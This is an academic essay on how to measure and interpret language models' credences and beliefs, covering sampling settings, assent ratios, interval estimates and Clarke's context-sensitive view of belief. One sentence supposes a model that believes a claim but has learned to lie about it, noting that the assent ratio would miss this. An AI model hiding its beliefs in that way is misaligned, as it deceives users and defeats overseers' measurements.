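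Their third claim, the epistemic one, is that the usual techniques may fail to measure a model's credences even if it has them. They argue this separately for stated confidence, repeated sampling and output probabilities.

### Asking once and asking many times

When a model states its confidence, the program picks the figure at random. The model might output "75%" on one run and "90%" on the next, so it is partly luck whether it reports its credence correctly. Having it reason step by step first doesn't help, because the final figure is still one of several it could have reached. This objection to stated confidence is sound but limited. A report that varies between runs can still give a rough estimate of the credence, and Keeling and Street accept that people's reports of their credences are also only approximately accurate. Stephanie Lin's warning about imitation is more serious, because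 a model's reports could be consistent across many runs and still have nothing to do with its own state.

Asking the same question many times and counting the answers averages out the chance in any single answer, but the counts depend on settings that the experimenter chooses. The toy model's 60% for "Canberra" becomes 78% at a temperature of 0.5 and 47% at a temperature of 2. Another setting, top-k, keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. If *k* is 2, the model never answers "Melbourne", and "Canberra" rises to 67%. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*, so with *p* at 0.5 the model answers "Canberra" every time.

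The network is the same in all these cases, so if its credences are encoded in its trained weights, at most one of the frequencies can match them. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a top-p of 1, which keeps every token. This removes the distortion, but they still see no mechanism that would make the frequencies follow a credence. The model might answer "Canberra" 60 times in 100 because it is 60% confident, or because "Canberra" came next in 60% of the similar text it was trained on.

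### From "yes" to the Minimal Assent Connection

An experimenter can tie output probabilities to a whole claim by asking a yes-or-no question. What Keeling and Street call the simple bridge principle equates a model's credence in *p* with the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether *p*. But the model could also agree by answering "Sure" or "Absolutely". If "Yes" has a probability of 50%, "Sure" 15% and "Absolutely" 5%, the simple principle gives a credence of 0.50 and ignores the other two answers. The additive bridge principle adds the probabilities of synonymous answers, which gives 0.70. A problem remains because the model also gives some probability to tokens that don't answer the question, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the totals for agreeing and disagreeing don't add up to one.

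Dividing by their sum solves that problem. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists propose this in *Are language models rational?*, which they revised in November 2025. They call the proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. Let *as*(*p*) be the total probability of every answer that assents after "Is it the case that *p*?", and *ds*(*p*) the total for every answer that dissents. Then the model's credence is:

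$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model is asked "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and assigns a probability of 0.54 to assenting, 0.06 to dissenting and 0.40 to all other text. Its credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90.

Answers can be several tokens long, such as "I couldn't agree more", and there are too many to list. In practice, Hofweber and colleagues allow a Yes-No approximation that counts only "yes" and "no", and they leave it to experiments to show how accurate the approximation is for a given model. It will sometimes misclassify answers such as "No doubt about it", which begins with "No" but expresses agreement.

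They prefer not to tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", though doing so would leave little other text to discard. An added instruction changes the text that the model is continuing, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it stands.

### What the ratio leaves out

Some of the discarded 0.40 may be harmless to discard, such as a reply that an AI model can't address such questions. Discarding all of it assumes that it carries no information about *p*, or that it would split nine to one between "yes" and "no" if the model had to choose. The share for assent would be 0.54 instead of 0.90 if it all went to "no", and 0.94 if it all went to "yes". The formula also gives 0.90 when assent has a probability of 0.009, dissent 0.001 and other text 0.99, although that model hardly ever answers the question.

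Keeling and Street consider the same formula under the name "normalised bridge principle" and reject it. They point out that the other text includes "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which express attitudes to *p* just as "yes" and "no" do. If "yes" counts because of what it means, "probably" should count too. But including it mixes two scales, the probability that the model outputs the word and the degree of confidence the word expresses. There is no obvious way to combine 70% on "yes" and 12% on "probably" into one number.

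Hofweber and colleagues leave such phrases out deliberately. In their view, a model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is very high. If the probability of that phrase helped determine the credence, the credence would not be a fully independent check on whether the model should say it. This is a good reason to exclude the phrases when comparing a model's stated confidence with its actual confidence. But the omitted phrases are still informative. If the whole 0.40 went to "I'm not sure", a credence of 0.90 would be hard to defend.

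The ratio also measures only revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. If a model believed *p* but had learned to lie about it, the ratio would give the model a low credence in *p*. Hofweber and colleagues say their approach doesn't work for such a model.

### Which models ought to be coherent

The formula assigns credences to any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues think that only some models are rationally required to have coherent ones. A base model learns from text that contradicts itself, so it may do its job well even if it gives both *p* and its negation a credence above 0.5. They call such a model arational, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to it. Training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's internal states the further aim of being true. Training text that developers selected for its truth might do the same, as might a camera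 feed.

The philosopher James Joyce argued that a believer who aims at truth should have coherent credences. The argument uses the Brier score to measure inaccuracy, adding up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Canberra is Australia's capital and 0.3 that it isn't. If Canberra is the capital, the score is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If it isn't, the score is 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.30. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to one, would score 0.08 and 1.28, so they are more accurate whether or not Canberra is the capital. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the truth is.

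It is less clear that ordinary chat training gives a model this aim. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise. Even if the norm applies, incoherent credences in a chat model are hard to interpret. The model may be irrational, or it may have learned faithfully from incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by training new models on data with a known amount of incoherence.

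### Testing the ratio

The shares for "yes" and "no" on a single question always sum to one because the formula divides by their total, so testing coherence requires a second question. If the credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.90, the share for "yes" on "Is it the case that Canberra is not the capital?" should be 0.10. Li, He and Li (2026) ran this kind of test in *Beyond Calibration* on the chat model Qwen3.8-27B, using what is in effect the Yes-No approximation, and found that the sum of the two figures differed from one by 0.293 on average.

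At least some of this incoherence probably comes from the measuring. Li and colleagues also had the model state its probabilities, and those sums were on average too high, while the sums from token probabilities were too low. Two accurate measures of the same beliefs shouldn't err in opposite directions. Hofweber and colleagues could instead count the incoherence against the model's rationality, since their definition doesn't require the two figures to sum to one, but that reply is weak because it would protect the definition from any result of this sort.

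Paraphrase causes a similar difficulty. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but models can give them different output probabilities. Keeling and Street object that tying a bridge principle to one wording is arbitrary. An average over many wordings would depend less on any one of them, but someone would still have to choose the wordings and explain why their average is the credence. The objection is stronger when the effect is larger. A ratio that varies between 0.88 and 0.92 is like any slightly noisy measurement, but if it drops from 0.9 to 0.4, there is no single value to call the credence. Rewording may not be the largest source of instability. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) reports that in three small open models, the mismatch between the probabilities stated for a claim and for its opposite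 was two to ten times the change from a paraphrase.

Chat training raises a deeper problem. Suppose a model has an internal state that amounts to 60% confidence in *p*, and its trainers give it one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers "yes" with probability *q*, its expected reward is:

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is greatest when *q* is 1, so rewarding true answers pushes the ratio towards 1 for everything the model considers more likely than not. Developers often limit how far such training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect. Still, training that is supposed to make a model's states aim at truth can also make its output probabilities a worse guide to how strongly it believes something. Rewarding the model for well-calibrated stated probabilities wouldn't create the same pressure.

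Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Right after the question, the most likely next tokens begin that reasoning, so "yes" and "no" both have tiny probabilities, and the share of their combined probability that goes to "yes" means little. After the reasoning, that share is usually close to 0 or 1, because the text already contains the conclusion. Suppose 60 of 100 chains conclude that Canberra is the capital, and the share is 0.99 after each of those and 0.01 after each of the rest. The average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. That is a more plausible credence than 0.99, but it comes from repeated sampling and has the weaknesses of that method. Li and colleagues turned off their model's reasoning mode, so their result doesn't show how coherent such averages would be.

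### Intervals in place of single numbers

A credence of 0.5 can reflect either knowledge that the chances are even or a lack of any relevant knowledge. Someone may have this credence both that a fair coin will land heads and that the first of two unfamiliar teams will win a match. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking models for an interval instead of a single number, from the smallest plausible probability to the largest defensible one. A model might give 0.5 at both ends for the coin, and 0.1 to 0.9 for the match.

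When a model gives a lower and an upper probability for each of several possible answers, the lower ones must sum to at most one and the upper ones to at least one. A model might give Canberra 0.50 to 0.80, Sydney 0.15 to 0.40 and Melbourne 0.05 to 0.15. The lower probabilities sum to 0.70, and Yang and colleagues use the remaining 0.30 as an estimate of how unsettled the probabilities themselves are. Their procedure repeats the request until the lower probabilities sum to no more than one, so meeting that condition isn't evidence that the model is coherent.

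As one alternative, they collect single probabilities from several models, or from several runs of one model, and use the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval. As another, they ask for possibility scores, which rate how plausible each answer is and don't have to sum to one. A model can then give a high score to "none of the above" without lowering its score for Canberra.

In one experiment, GPT-5 mini had to work out a rule for transforming strings of letters. As it saw more examples, its errors and the interval measure of its uncertainty both fell, but its ordinary stated uncertainty stayed too high. On factual questions, the experimenters measured how often a wrong answer received more uncertainty than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, intervals scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on three sets of questions, and a single stated confidence scored between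 0.67 and 0.73. For GPT-5, the two methods scored almost the same, and the single stated confidence did slightly better on one set.

These intervals are still statements that the model makes when asked. Yang and colleagues assume that such statements are approximately rational but concede that they can't fully verify this. A model that can imitate human talk about being 80% sure can presumably imitate talk about being between 70% and 90% sure, so the worry about imitation applies to intervals too.

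*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead describes how to get intervals from several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of one fixed model. Each adapter produces its own probabilities, and the spread of these probabilities sets the bounds for each candidate answer. The model commits to an answer only if no probability distribution within the bounds favours a rival. With the intervals above, it would commit to Canberra because Canberra's lowest probability, 0.50, exceeds Sydney's highest, 0.40. If Sydney's interval reached 0.55, the model would return both cities. This rule doesn't need a threshold like the one in the Lockean thesis, but whether the model commits depends on how much the adapters differ and which candidates it compares.

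### The alternatives that each measure fixes

The simple and additive principles measure the probability of "yes" against every other text that could follow, so neither fixes a set of answers in advance. The Minimal Assent Connection always uses two answers, assent and dissent. These cover every city that might be the capital, since "no" is correct for any capital other than Canberra, but they don't allow for suspending judgement or rejecting the question. A multiple-choice measure that divides by the total probability of the offered letters is limited to the options the experimenter listed. Counting replies to an open question leaves the set of answers open, unless a top-k or top-p setting has excluded the less likely replies. Yang and colleagues' intervals cover a list of candidate answers that either comes with the question or is generated by the model beforehand. Only the possibility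 scores explicitly allow for an answer outside the list.

These differences matter when an experimenter wants to know whether a model's confidence depends on which alternatives are mentioned. If the measure divides by the total for the remaining options, dropping Melbourne from a quiz raises the measured confidence in Canberra even if nothing in the network has changed. Reporting the probabilities before the division would show whether the model itself had responded to the change. With the Minimal Assent Connection, the two alternatives stay the same whether or not Melbourne has been mentioned. If mentioning it earlier in the conversation changes the ratio, the change comes from the model's response to the added text rather than from the measure's arithmetic.

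## Belief as certainty among the live alternatives

Every measure of confidence covers some set of answers, and experimenters usually treat the choice of set as a technical matter. But according to Roger Clarke's sensitivism, what a person believes and how confident she is can change with her live alternatives, the possibilities she takes seriously at the moment. If he is right, and the same is true of models, a model that is more confident in "Canberra" when choosing between two cities than when answering an open question hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

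### Credence 1 in a context

In a 2013 paper, *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, Clarke argued that believing something outright means giving it credence 1, and that credences vary with the live alternatives even when the evidence stays the same.

The first thesis would be hard to accept without the second. Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, points out that she would confidently say that London is in England and that Bern is in Switzerland, though she is surer about London. She can imagine being wrong about either. If credence 1 meant excluding every error she could imagine, she would believe neither, and people would have almost no beliefs. On Clarke's view, credence 1 only requires her to ignore those errors at the time. While she isn't considering whether she has misremembered, Bern is in Switzerland in every possibility she takes seriously, and her credence is 1.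 If she begins to wonder, her credence drops and she stops believing it, although she has learned nothing new about Switzerland.

One reason to require credence 1 for belief is that any lower threshold seems arbitrary, since nobody can explain why belief should begin at 0.75 and not at 0.749. Clarke thinks having no doubt differs in kind from having some. In her exchange with him, Staffel adds that someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain also has a credence of 0.1 in no rain, and so treats neither as true. Requiring credence 1 also keeps beliefs consistent. If a person's credences obey the laws of probability, the claims they give credence 1 can't contradict each other, and whatever follows from those claims has credence 1 too.

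Clarke represents possibilities as points and a context as the set of points the believer takes seriously. The believer's credence in a claim is roughly the proportion of those points at which the claim is true. Each context has its own local credence function, and a global function covers all the points.

He needs the global function because of a standard rule called conditionalisation. According to this rule, someone who learns *q* should change her credence in *p* to her earlier credence in *p* given *q*. But if she already gives *p* credence 1, all of her credence in *q* lies where *p* is also true, so:

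$$Cr(p \mid q) = \frac{Cr(p \wedge q)}{Cr(q)} = \frac{Cr(q)}{Cr(q)} = 1$$

If a believer has a credence of 1, nothing she learns can lower it. That suits absolute certainty, but an ordinary belief, such as the belief that Bern is in Switzerland, should be open to revision. Clarke's global credence function therefore also covers possibilities that the believer is currently ignoring, so her credence can fall when she starts to consider them.

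This view separates credence 1 from certainty in the everyday sense. Staffel believes that the 9.30 bus will get her to the office by 10, and on most days she relies on it. On a day when being late would be a disaster, she treats the bus as only very likely to be on time and takes an earlier one. If she were certain in the everyday sense, she would rely on the 9.30 bus every day.

### The lottery and the preface

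In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999 as long as you take the possibility of its winning seriously. A bigger lottery brings your credence closer to 1 but never to 1, so you don't believe that the ticket will lose. As Keefe explains, Clarke uses this to argue against any threshold for belief below 1, because in a large enough lottery your credence would exceed the threshold without your believing that the ticket will lose.

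You might still ignore the possibility that ticket 1 wins while planning next year's budget. Your credence that it will lose is then 1, and each other ticket's chance of winning rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. But you can't ignore the possibility of a win for every ticket while taking it for granted that one of them wins, because no possibilities would be left. So there is no context in which you believe both that every ticket will lose and that one will win.

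In Clarke's treatment of the preface paradox, the author can be consistent. While writing a chapter, she ignores the chance that she has misread a source, and she believes what she writes. Suppose that the book makes 300 claims, that her credence in each is 0.99, and that she takes every possible error seriously when she writes the preface. She then doesn't believe any of the claims outright. She doesn't quite believe that the book contains a mistake either, because her credence in that is only 0.95.

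To say without hedging that the book contains a mistake, she would have to ignore the possibility that the whole book is correct, which has a probability of about 0.049. Her credence that there is a mistake would then be 1, and her credence in each claim would fall slightly, to (0.99 − 0.049) / 0.951, or about 0.9895. Her beliefs are consistent while she writes the chapter and while she writes the preface, but the two sets of beliefs are inconsistent with each other. The same account could cover the chat model that answers without hedging and predicts that some of those answers are wrong.

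Keefe objects that a responsible author considers how her claims could be false as she writes, rather than ignoring those possibilities. She finds arguments against them and becomes more confident as a result. Clarke can reply that she may consider a possibility and still rule it out, because ruling out, in his sense, is psychological and doesn't require conclusive evidence. But Keefe's author accepts that her arguments leave some chance of error, and it is hard to see how she can acknowledge that chance and still have a credence of exactly 1.

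### What a speaker must believe to be sincere

In *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, Clarke defends sensitivism about outright belief without relying on credences. He combines the commonplace that an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes it with Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation, in which participants share a common ground of things they take for granted. On this account, a speaker who asserts something aims to add it to the common ground, which rules out some possibilities that were still open.

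In one of Clarke's examples, Amanda and her friends are looking at a large gull in a garden. She can tell a lesser black-backed gull from a great black-backed gull only by the legs, which she can't see. The garden is far enough inland that she thinks everyone has already ruled out the great black-backed gull. When she says "It's a black-backed gull", she means to convey that it is a lesser one. Near the sea, she would use the same sentence to leave both kinds open. So to be sincere, she has to believe something more specific inland than she would near the sea.

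But she seems to assert the same thing in both places. Clarke supports this with the example of Hugh, who has seen a headline about an election in the invented country of Freedonia and says "Firefly won the election." Hugh doesn't know which office Firefly won. Some listeners assume the election was for president and others assume it was for prime minister, but we would report that Hugh asserted the same thing to both groups.

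So the belief a speaker needs to be sincere varies with the common ground, even though the asserted claim stays the same. If sincerity also requires believing exactly that claim, then what counts as believing it must vary with the common ground too. More precisely, it varies with what the speaker takes the common ground to be, since speakers can be honestly mistaken about what their listeners assume.

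The argument depends on applying the commonplace strictly. A critic could say that to be sincere, Amanda must believe everything she means to convey, not just the claim we report her as asserting. She would then need different beliefs in the two places, but belief wouldn't depend on context. This reply gives up the neat match between sincere assertion and belief that Clarke wants to keep, but that may be a minor loss.

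Suppose a model can make assertions. Answering "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" would rule out every other city, but giving the same answer to "Is it Canberra or Sydney?" would rule out only Sydney. On Clarke's account, the model could sincerely give the second answer without having an opinion about Melbourne.

Clarke also describes how mentioning a possibility can end a belief without providing any evidence. His model ranks possibilities by how strongly the believer is disposed to rule them out. In a given context, she believes whatever is true in all the least ruled-out possibilities that she is considering. Take four possibilities:

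- She has two hands.
- She has one hand, having lost the other in an accident.
- She is a handless brain in a vat, with experiences as of having two hands.
- She is a handless brain in a vat, with experiences as of having one hand.

Normally she considers only the first two. She experiences having two hands, so she rules out the accident and believes that she has two hands. Then a sceptic asks how she knows that she isn't a brain in a vat. The third possibility is now live, and since it would look exactly like the first, she can't rule it out in favour of the first. She now believes only what is true in both, so she no longer believes that she has hands. She still needn't think the vat is as likely as ordinary life, because the ranking represents what she is disposed to rule out, not how probable she thinks it is.

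A possibility can end a belief only if the believer takes it seriously. Clarke suspects that his grandmother would go on believing she has hands even after talking to a sceptic. Likewise, a prompt that mentions Melbourne needn't end a model's belief that Canberra is Australia's capital, because the model may consider Melbourne and rule it out.

In the vat example, the ranking stays the same and only the set of live possibilities grows. In a language model, the trained weights could serve as the ranking, and the prompt could determine which possibilities are live. Whether the model believes something could then change from prompt to prompt while its weights stay the same.

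### Changing the belief or changing the report

Contextualism, in the sense used here, is the view that the truth of "S believes *p*" depends on the context of the person who says it, much as the truth of "It's raining here" depends on where the speaker is. Keefe gives an example that suggests such a view. On an ordinary day she would readily say she believes that the bank is open on Saturday, but she would hold back if a friend's life depended on it. Her evidence is the same in both cases, and arguably so is her credence, but she must be more confident to say she believes it when the stakes are high.

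Two people could then appear to disagree about what a model believes without contradicting each other. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.90 that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A tourist choosing a destination says "It believes that Canberra is the capital", and an engineer checking answers for an atlas says "It doesn't believe that." If the tourist's context sets a standard of 0.8 and the engineer's a standard of 0.99, both are right. A sensitivist would say that at most one of them is right, depending on which possibilities the model ignores.

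In *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019), Sarah Moss argues that the standard for belief is always certainty, and that everyday belief reports are often loose speech. People say that a train arrived at three o'clock when it arrived at two minutes past, as long as the two minutes don't matter. Similarly, we can say that a person believes something if she is close enough to certain for the purposes of the conversation. As evidence, Moss points out that saying Smith believes both that Jones smokes and that Jones might not smoke sounds like a criticism of Smith, as we would expect if belief leaves no room for doubt.

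Keefe replies that "Jones believes *p*, but he isn't certain of it" sounds perfectly reasonable. Moss's defenders could compare it with "The train arrived at three, but not exactly at three", which also sounds reasonable even though the second half corrects the first. Neither example settles much, because each side can explain the sentence that seems to count against it.

If a model has a credence of 0.98 that Canberra is the capital, Moss could allow us to say loosely that the model believes it. At 0.60 that would usually be too loose, although philosophers who think belief is weak might accept it if Canberra is the model's best answer. On Moss's account, changing the topic of conversation affects only how much inaccuracy listeners will tolerate, not the model's attitude or the literal truth of the report.

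### Removing cities from the question

Suppose a model answers an open question about Australia's capital with probabilities of 0.60 for Canberra, 0.25 for Sydney, 0.10 for Melbourne and 0.05 for all other answers together. Treat these as its credences. A second prompt asks it to choose between Canberra and Sydney. If the only effect is to remove the other answers, the remaining probabilities total 0.85 and the new credence in Canberra is:

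$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.25} \approx 0.706$$

The credence in Sydney becomes 0.294. If the model ignored Sydney as well, Canberra would be the only live answer, with a credence of 0.60 / 0.60 = 1.

For the sensitivist, 0.60, 0.706 and 1 are the model's credences in three different contexts. Changing the prompt changes what the model believes, and in the third context it believes outright that Canberra is the capital. None of this is inconsistent. A contextualist can say that the credence is 0.60 throughout, and that whether "It believes that Canberra is the capital" is true depends on the standards of the people describing the model. On this view, 0.706 is the model's conditional credence in Canberra, given that the capital is one of these two cities. All sides can accept that figure, so finding it in an experiment wouldn't support sensitivism over its rivals.

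Removing answers and rescaling the rest preserves the ratios between those that remain. Canberra and Sydney have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 before the removal and 0.706 and 0.294 after it, a ratio of 2.4 to 1 in both cases. Neither Clarke nor Staffel proposes an experiment based on this, but their discussion suggests one. If a framing only removes alternatives, the ratio should stay at 2.4 to 1. If a two-option prompt instead yields 0.90 for Canberra and 0.10 for Sydney, the ratio has risen to 9 to 1, so the prompt has done more than remove Melbourne and the other answers.

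The extra effect may be a bias towards whichever city the prompt lists first, or it may be justified because the choice of options is evidence. A quiz writer who knows that the capital is Canberra will probably offer Sydney as the tempting wrong answer. If the capital were Sydney, the writer might well have offered Melbourne. If this pair of options is 3.75 times as likely when Canberra is the right answer, the ratio should rise from 2.4 to 2.4 × 3.75 = 9, and the model ought to have a credence of 0.90. Reversing the order of the options would help to separate the two explanations.

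The test needs a fresh set of answers from the second prompt, because dividing the old probabilities by 0.85 will always preserve the ratio. Sampling also adds noise. If 100 replies to the open question include 60 for Canberra and 25 for Sydney, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.5 to 3.8. A ratio of 3 to 1 on the second prompt would therefore be very weak evidence of an extra effect, but 90 replies for Canberra and 10 for Sydney would be good evidence.

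### Whether Clarke is committed to the ratio

Staffel calls the procedure behind this calculation pseudo-conditionalisation. The believer temporarily treats something as true and updates as if she had learned it. In her exchange with Clarke, Staffel illustrates this with a tennis match that you think is in New York (0.48), Boston (0.48) or Los Angeles (0.04). The chance of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in Los Angeles, so your credence in rain should be 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772. If you ignore Los Angeles, your credences in New York and Boston rise to 0.5 each and your credence in rain becomes 0.8. Keeping it at 0.772 would be incoherent, because that figure includes the chance of rain in Los Angeles, which you are ignoring.

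Clarke's own commitment is much weaker than this. He defines a believer's credence in *p* given *Q* as the credence she would have in *p* in a context where *Q* captures what she believes. Her credence after moving to that context must therefore equal her earlier conditional credence, but only by definition. It need not equal the ratio of two earlier credences. Clarke says that his theory is about belief as it is, not rational belief, and that he doesn't assume credences obey the laws of probability.

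If the model's credence in Canberra jumps from 0.60 to 0.90, that doesn't refute Clarke's theory, because the conditional credence was 0.90 all along. The ratio test therefore applies only to a stronger view, on which a believer's credences are coherent within each context and related across contexts by pseudo-conditionalisation. Clarke finds it appealing to say that rational people should approximate pseudo-conditionalisation. By that standard, a change in the ratio from 2.4 to 2.6 would be a small departure and a change to 9 a large one, unless the options were evidence.

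### Deciding what a model ignores

This view is harder to apply to language models than to people. A person can fail to think of Melbourne, but the softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability. A sensitivist who treats output probabilities as credences therefore needs a rule for deciding which answers the model ignores. Otherwise, the view implies that the model has no beliefs.

Three kinds of rule are available. Truncated sampling uses a top-k or top-p setting to keep only the most likely answers. A probability cut-off drops every answer below some fixed value. The third rule treats the options named in the prompt as the live ones. With the probabilities above, and assuming that each city is a single token, they give these results:

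| Rule | Live answers | Credence in Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore nothing | All | 0.60 |
| Top-k with *k* = 2 | Canberra, Sydney | 0.706 |
| Top-p with *p* = 0.9 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.632 |
| Top-p with *p* = 0.5 | Canberra | 1 |
| Drop answers below 0.2 | Canberra, Sydney | 0.706 |
| Drop answers below 0.3 | Canberra | 1 |
| Prompt offers Canberra or Sydney | Canberra, Sydney | 0.706 |

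Top-k is the least plausible of these. If *k* is 2, the model could never believe a single answer outright, even one with a probability of 0.999. If *k* is 1, it would believe its most likely answer to every question, even one with a probability of only 0.02.

Top-p does better, but it brings back the threshold that credence 1 was supposed to avoid. Under top-p, an answer is the only one left exactly when its probability exceeds *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the model believes an answer when the answer's original probability is above 0.9, as on a Lockean view with the same threshold, and choosing 0.9 rather than 0.89 still needs a justification. Top-p does keep the model's beliefs about a single question consistent.

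When there are many questions, the results depend on whether the experimenter applies top-p to each question separately or to complete sets of answers. Suppose a model's best answer to each of 300 independent questions has a probability of 0.99, and *p* is 0.9. If she applies top-p to each question, the model believes all 300 answers and is certain that the whole set is right, which is the overconfidence that made the preface a paradox. If she applies it to complete sets, the set of all 300 best answers has a probability of only about 0.05, so the model doesn't believe that all its answers are right.

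The result of a fixed cut-off also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the answers. Suppose the model's 0.25 for Sydney consists of 0.13 for "Sydney" and 0.12 for "Sydney, New South Wales". Both fall below a cut-off of 0.2, so only Canberra is left and its credence rises from 0.706 to 1. Grouping answers by meaning would prevent this. But an engineer can change either kind of numerical rule without changing the network, so Keeling and Street's objection to sampling settings applies to both.

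The options in the prompt are closer to what Clarke has in mind, because they resemble the common ground of a conversation. But an open question doesn't list any options, and naming two cities doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore the others. If Melbourne's probability only falls from 0.10 to 0.08 when the prompt names two other cities, the model apparently hasn't ignored Melbourne. A prompt could also list "banana" as an option without making it a serious possibility.

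A fourth rule would be based on how the model uses a claim. In Staffel's description of belief, someone who treats a claim as true relies on it in reasoning and action. A model asked to plan a visit to Australia's parliament might book a hotel in Canberra and make no allowance for Sydney, even though "Sydney" still has some probability as an answer. This rule fits the philosophical idea best, since people also ignore possibilities that they would give some credence to if asked. But it is harder to apply, because the model might make allowances in one task and not in another. A sensitivist would expect some of this variation, so it is hard to tell a change of context from a mistake.

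### Objections about knowledge, bets and the live alternatives

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson distinguishes the strength of an outright belief from credence. He measures that strength by how far someone relies on the belief as a premise in practical reasoning, especially as the stakes rise. Before a lottery draw, your credence that your ticket will lose can be arbitrarily close to 1 even if you don't rely at all on the premise that it will lose. This suggests that outright belief isn't the top of the credence scale.

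The lottery case doesn't favor either view, because Clarke also denies that you believe your ticket will lose. He has more trouble explaining why some outright beliefs are stronger than others. Keefe's beliefs about London and Bern may both have credence 1 in an ordinary conversation, yet her belief about London is stronger. Clarke can say that she keeps it in more contexts, since it would take a more far-fetched story to make her doubt that London is in England. That account is reasonable, but it makes credence in a context a poor measure of how firmly someone believes something.

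Knowledge is also a problem for this view, because knowing something normally requires believing it. If a sceptic makes you stop believing that you have hands, you no longer know that you have them, even though your evidence is as good as before. Clarke accepts this and thinks it explains why sceptical arguments work on people. He doesn't say whether the sceptic has shown that you never knew or has only made you lose the knowledge temporarily. Anyone who thinks knowledge is harder to lose than this will prefer a view on which the sceptic changes only what people are willing to say.

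Clarke's view also seems to have odd consequences for betting. If you have credence 1 that Strasbourg is in France, you should be glad to stake everything you own on it to win £1. Clarke answers that being offered the bet would make you consider that you might be wrong, which would lower your credence. Keefe replies that even when nobody offers you such a bet and you are ignoring every possibility of error, you don't regard it as a good one. Clarke can weaken the tie between credence and betting, since he says in his reply to Staffel that belief is also constituted by its connections with assertion and reasoning. But he also says there that anyone who doesn't explain a credence of two-thirds by the bets a person regards as fair needs another account of what it means. Connections with assertion and reasoning don't obviously determine a specific number. Clarke's point about offered bets would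 also make models hard to test, because if offering a bet changes the context, an experimenter can't use one to find out how confident the model was beforehand.

Much of Keefe's criticism concerns the boundary between live and ignored possibilities. If only the possibilities someone is consciously considering are live, there will be too few to support fine differences in credence. If possibilities she would take seriously if asked also count, nearly everything she normally ignores becomes live, and she again has almost no beliefs. An intermediate view could count the possibilities she has vaguely in mind, but these have no sharp boundary. Clarke could accept a vague boundary, as we do for most ordinary concepts, but he would then lose one of his main arguments against a threshold below 1, that any such threshold would be vague or arbitrary. Keefe prefers to say that belief requires a high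 but vague level of confidence, and to give up the principle that it is always rational to believe what follows from one's beliefs.

She also argues that confidence can change while the live alternatives stay the same. An optimist and a pessimist may recognise the same unlikely ways for a plan to fail, but only the pessimist dwells on them. Considering more possibilities can even raise confidence, if each one turns out to be far-fetched when examined. Suppose adding "Think carefully" to a prompt raises a model's confidence in Canberra from 0.60 to 0.75, and every city remains live. The live alternatives then don't explain the change. A sensitivist can divide the possibilities more finely and claim that some of those are no longer live, but without independent evidence this only redescribes the result.

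Keefe suggests that the global credence better matches what we ordinarily mean by a degree of confidence, because it reflects doubts that a person has but is ignoring. In the Canberra case, the open-ended 0.60 comes closest to a global credence. The two-city figure of 0.706 would then be a conditional credence, and the 1 would reflect only what the model was taking for granted.

Staffel accepts that, if we represent degrees of belief as numbers from 0 to 1, belief is best modelled as credence 1 in a context. But she objects that keeping credences coherent when the context changes takes too much computation. Dropping Melbourne from a list of cities takes one division, but it should also change the model's credences about where the parliament meets and where ambassadors live. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. A popular explanation of why people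 have outright beliefs is that they simplify thinking, and Staffel argues that a rule can't be a genuine norm for belief if following it would cancel that benefit. Clarke agrees that people can't carry out the full calculation. That limit helps explain why a real believer might fail the ratio test, but it doesn't make the resulting credences coherent.

### When a change of context is only an excuse

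If every difference in a model's answers can count as a change of context, the model can never be inconsistent. Clarke's theory makes this worry hard to dismiss because it can describe almost any pattern of belief. Someone who considers only two possibilities at a time might believe *p* over *q*, *q* over *r*, and *r* over *p*. Clarke shows how to represent this apparently circular pattern by adding a second copy of one possibility, so that the believer considers one copy in one context and the other copy in another. He also discusses experiments in which incidental factors, even an untidy room, affect people's judgements, and replies that such factors give us reason to recognise more contexts. A person who judges one way on sunny days and the opposite way on rainy days has two sets of dispositions, and the theory can include both.

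This is acceptable in a theory that aims to describe irrational believers as well as rational ones, but it means that fitting a model's answers into the theory does not justify them. Clarke suggests that an account of rational belief could add requirements, such as that a believer hold particular beliefs in every context. For judging models, a natural requirement is that an experimenter can say, before seeing the answers, which alternatives each prompt leaves live.

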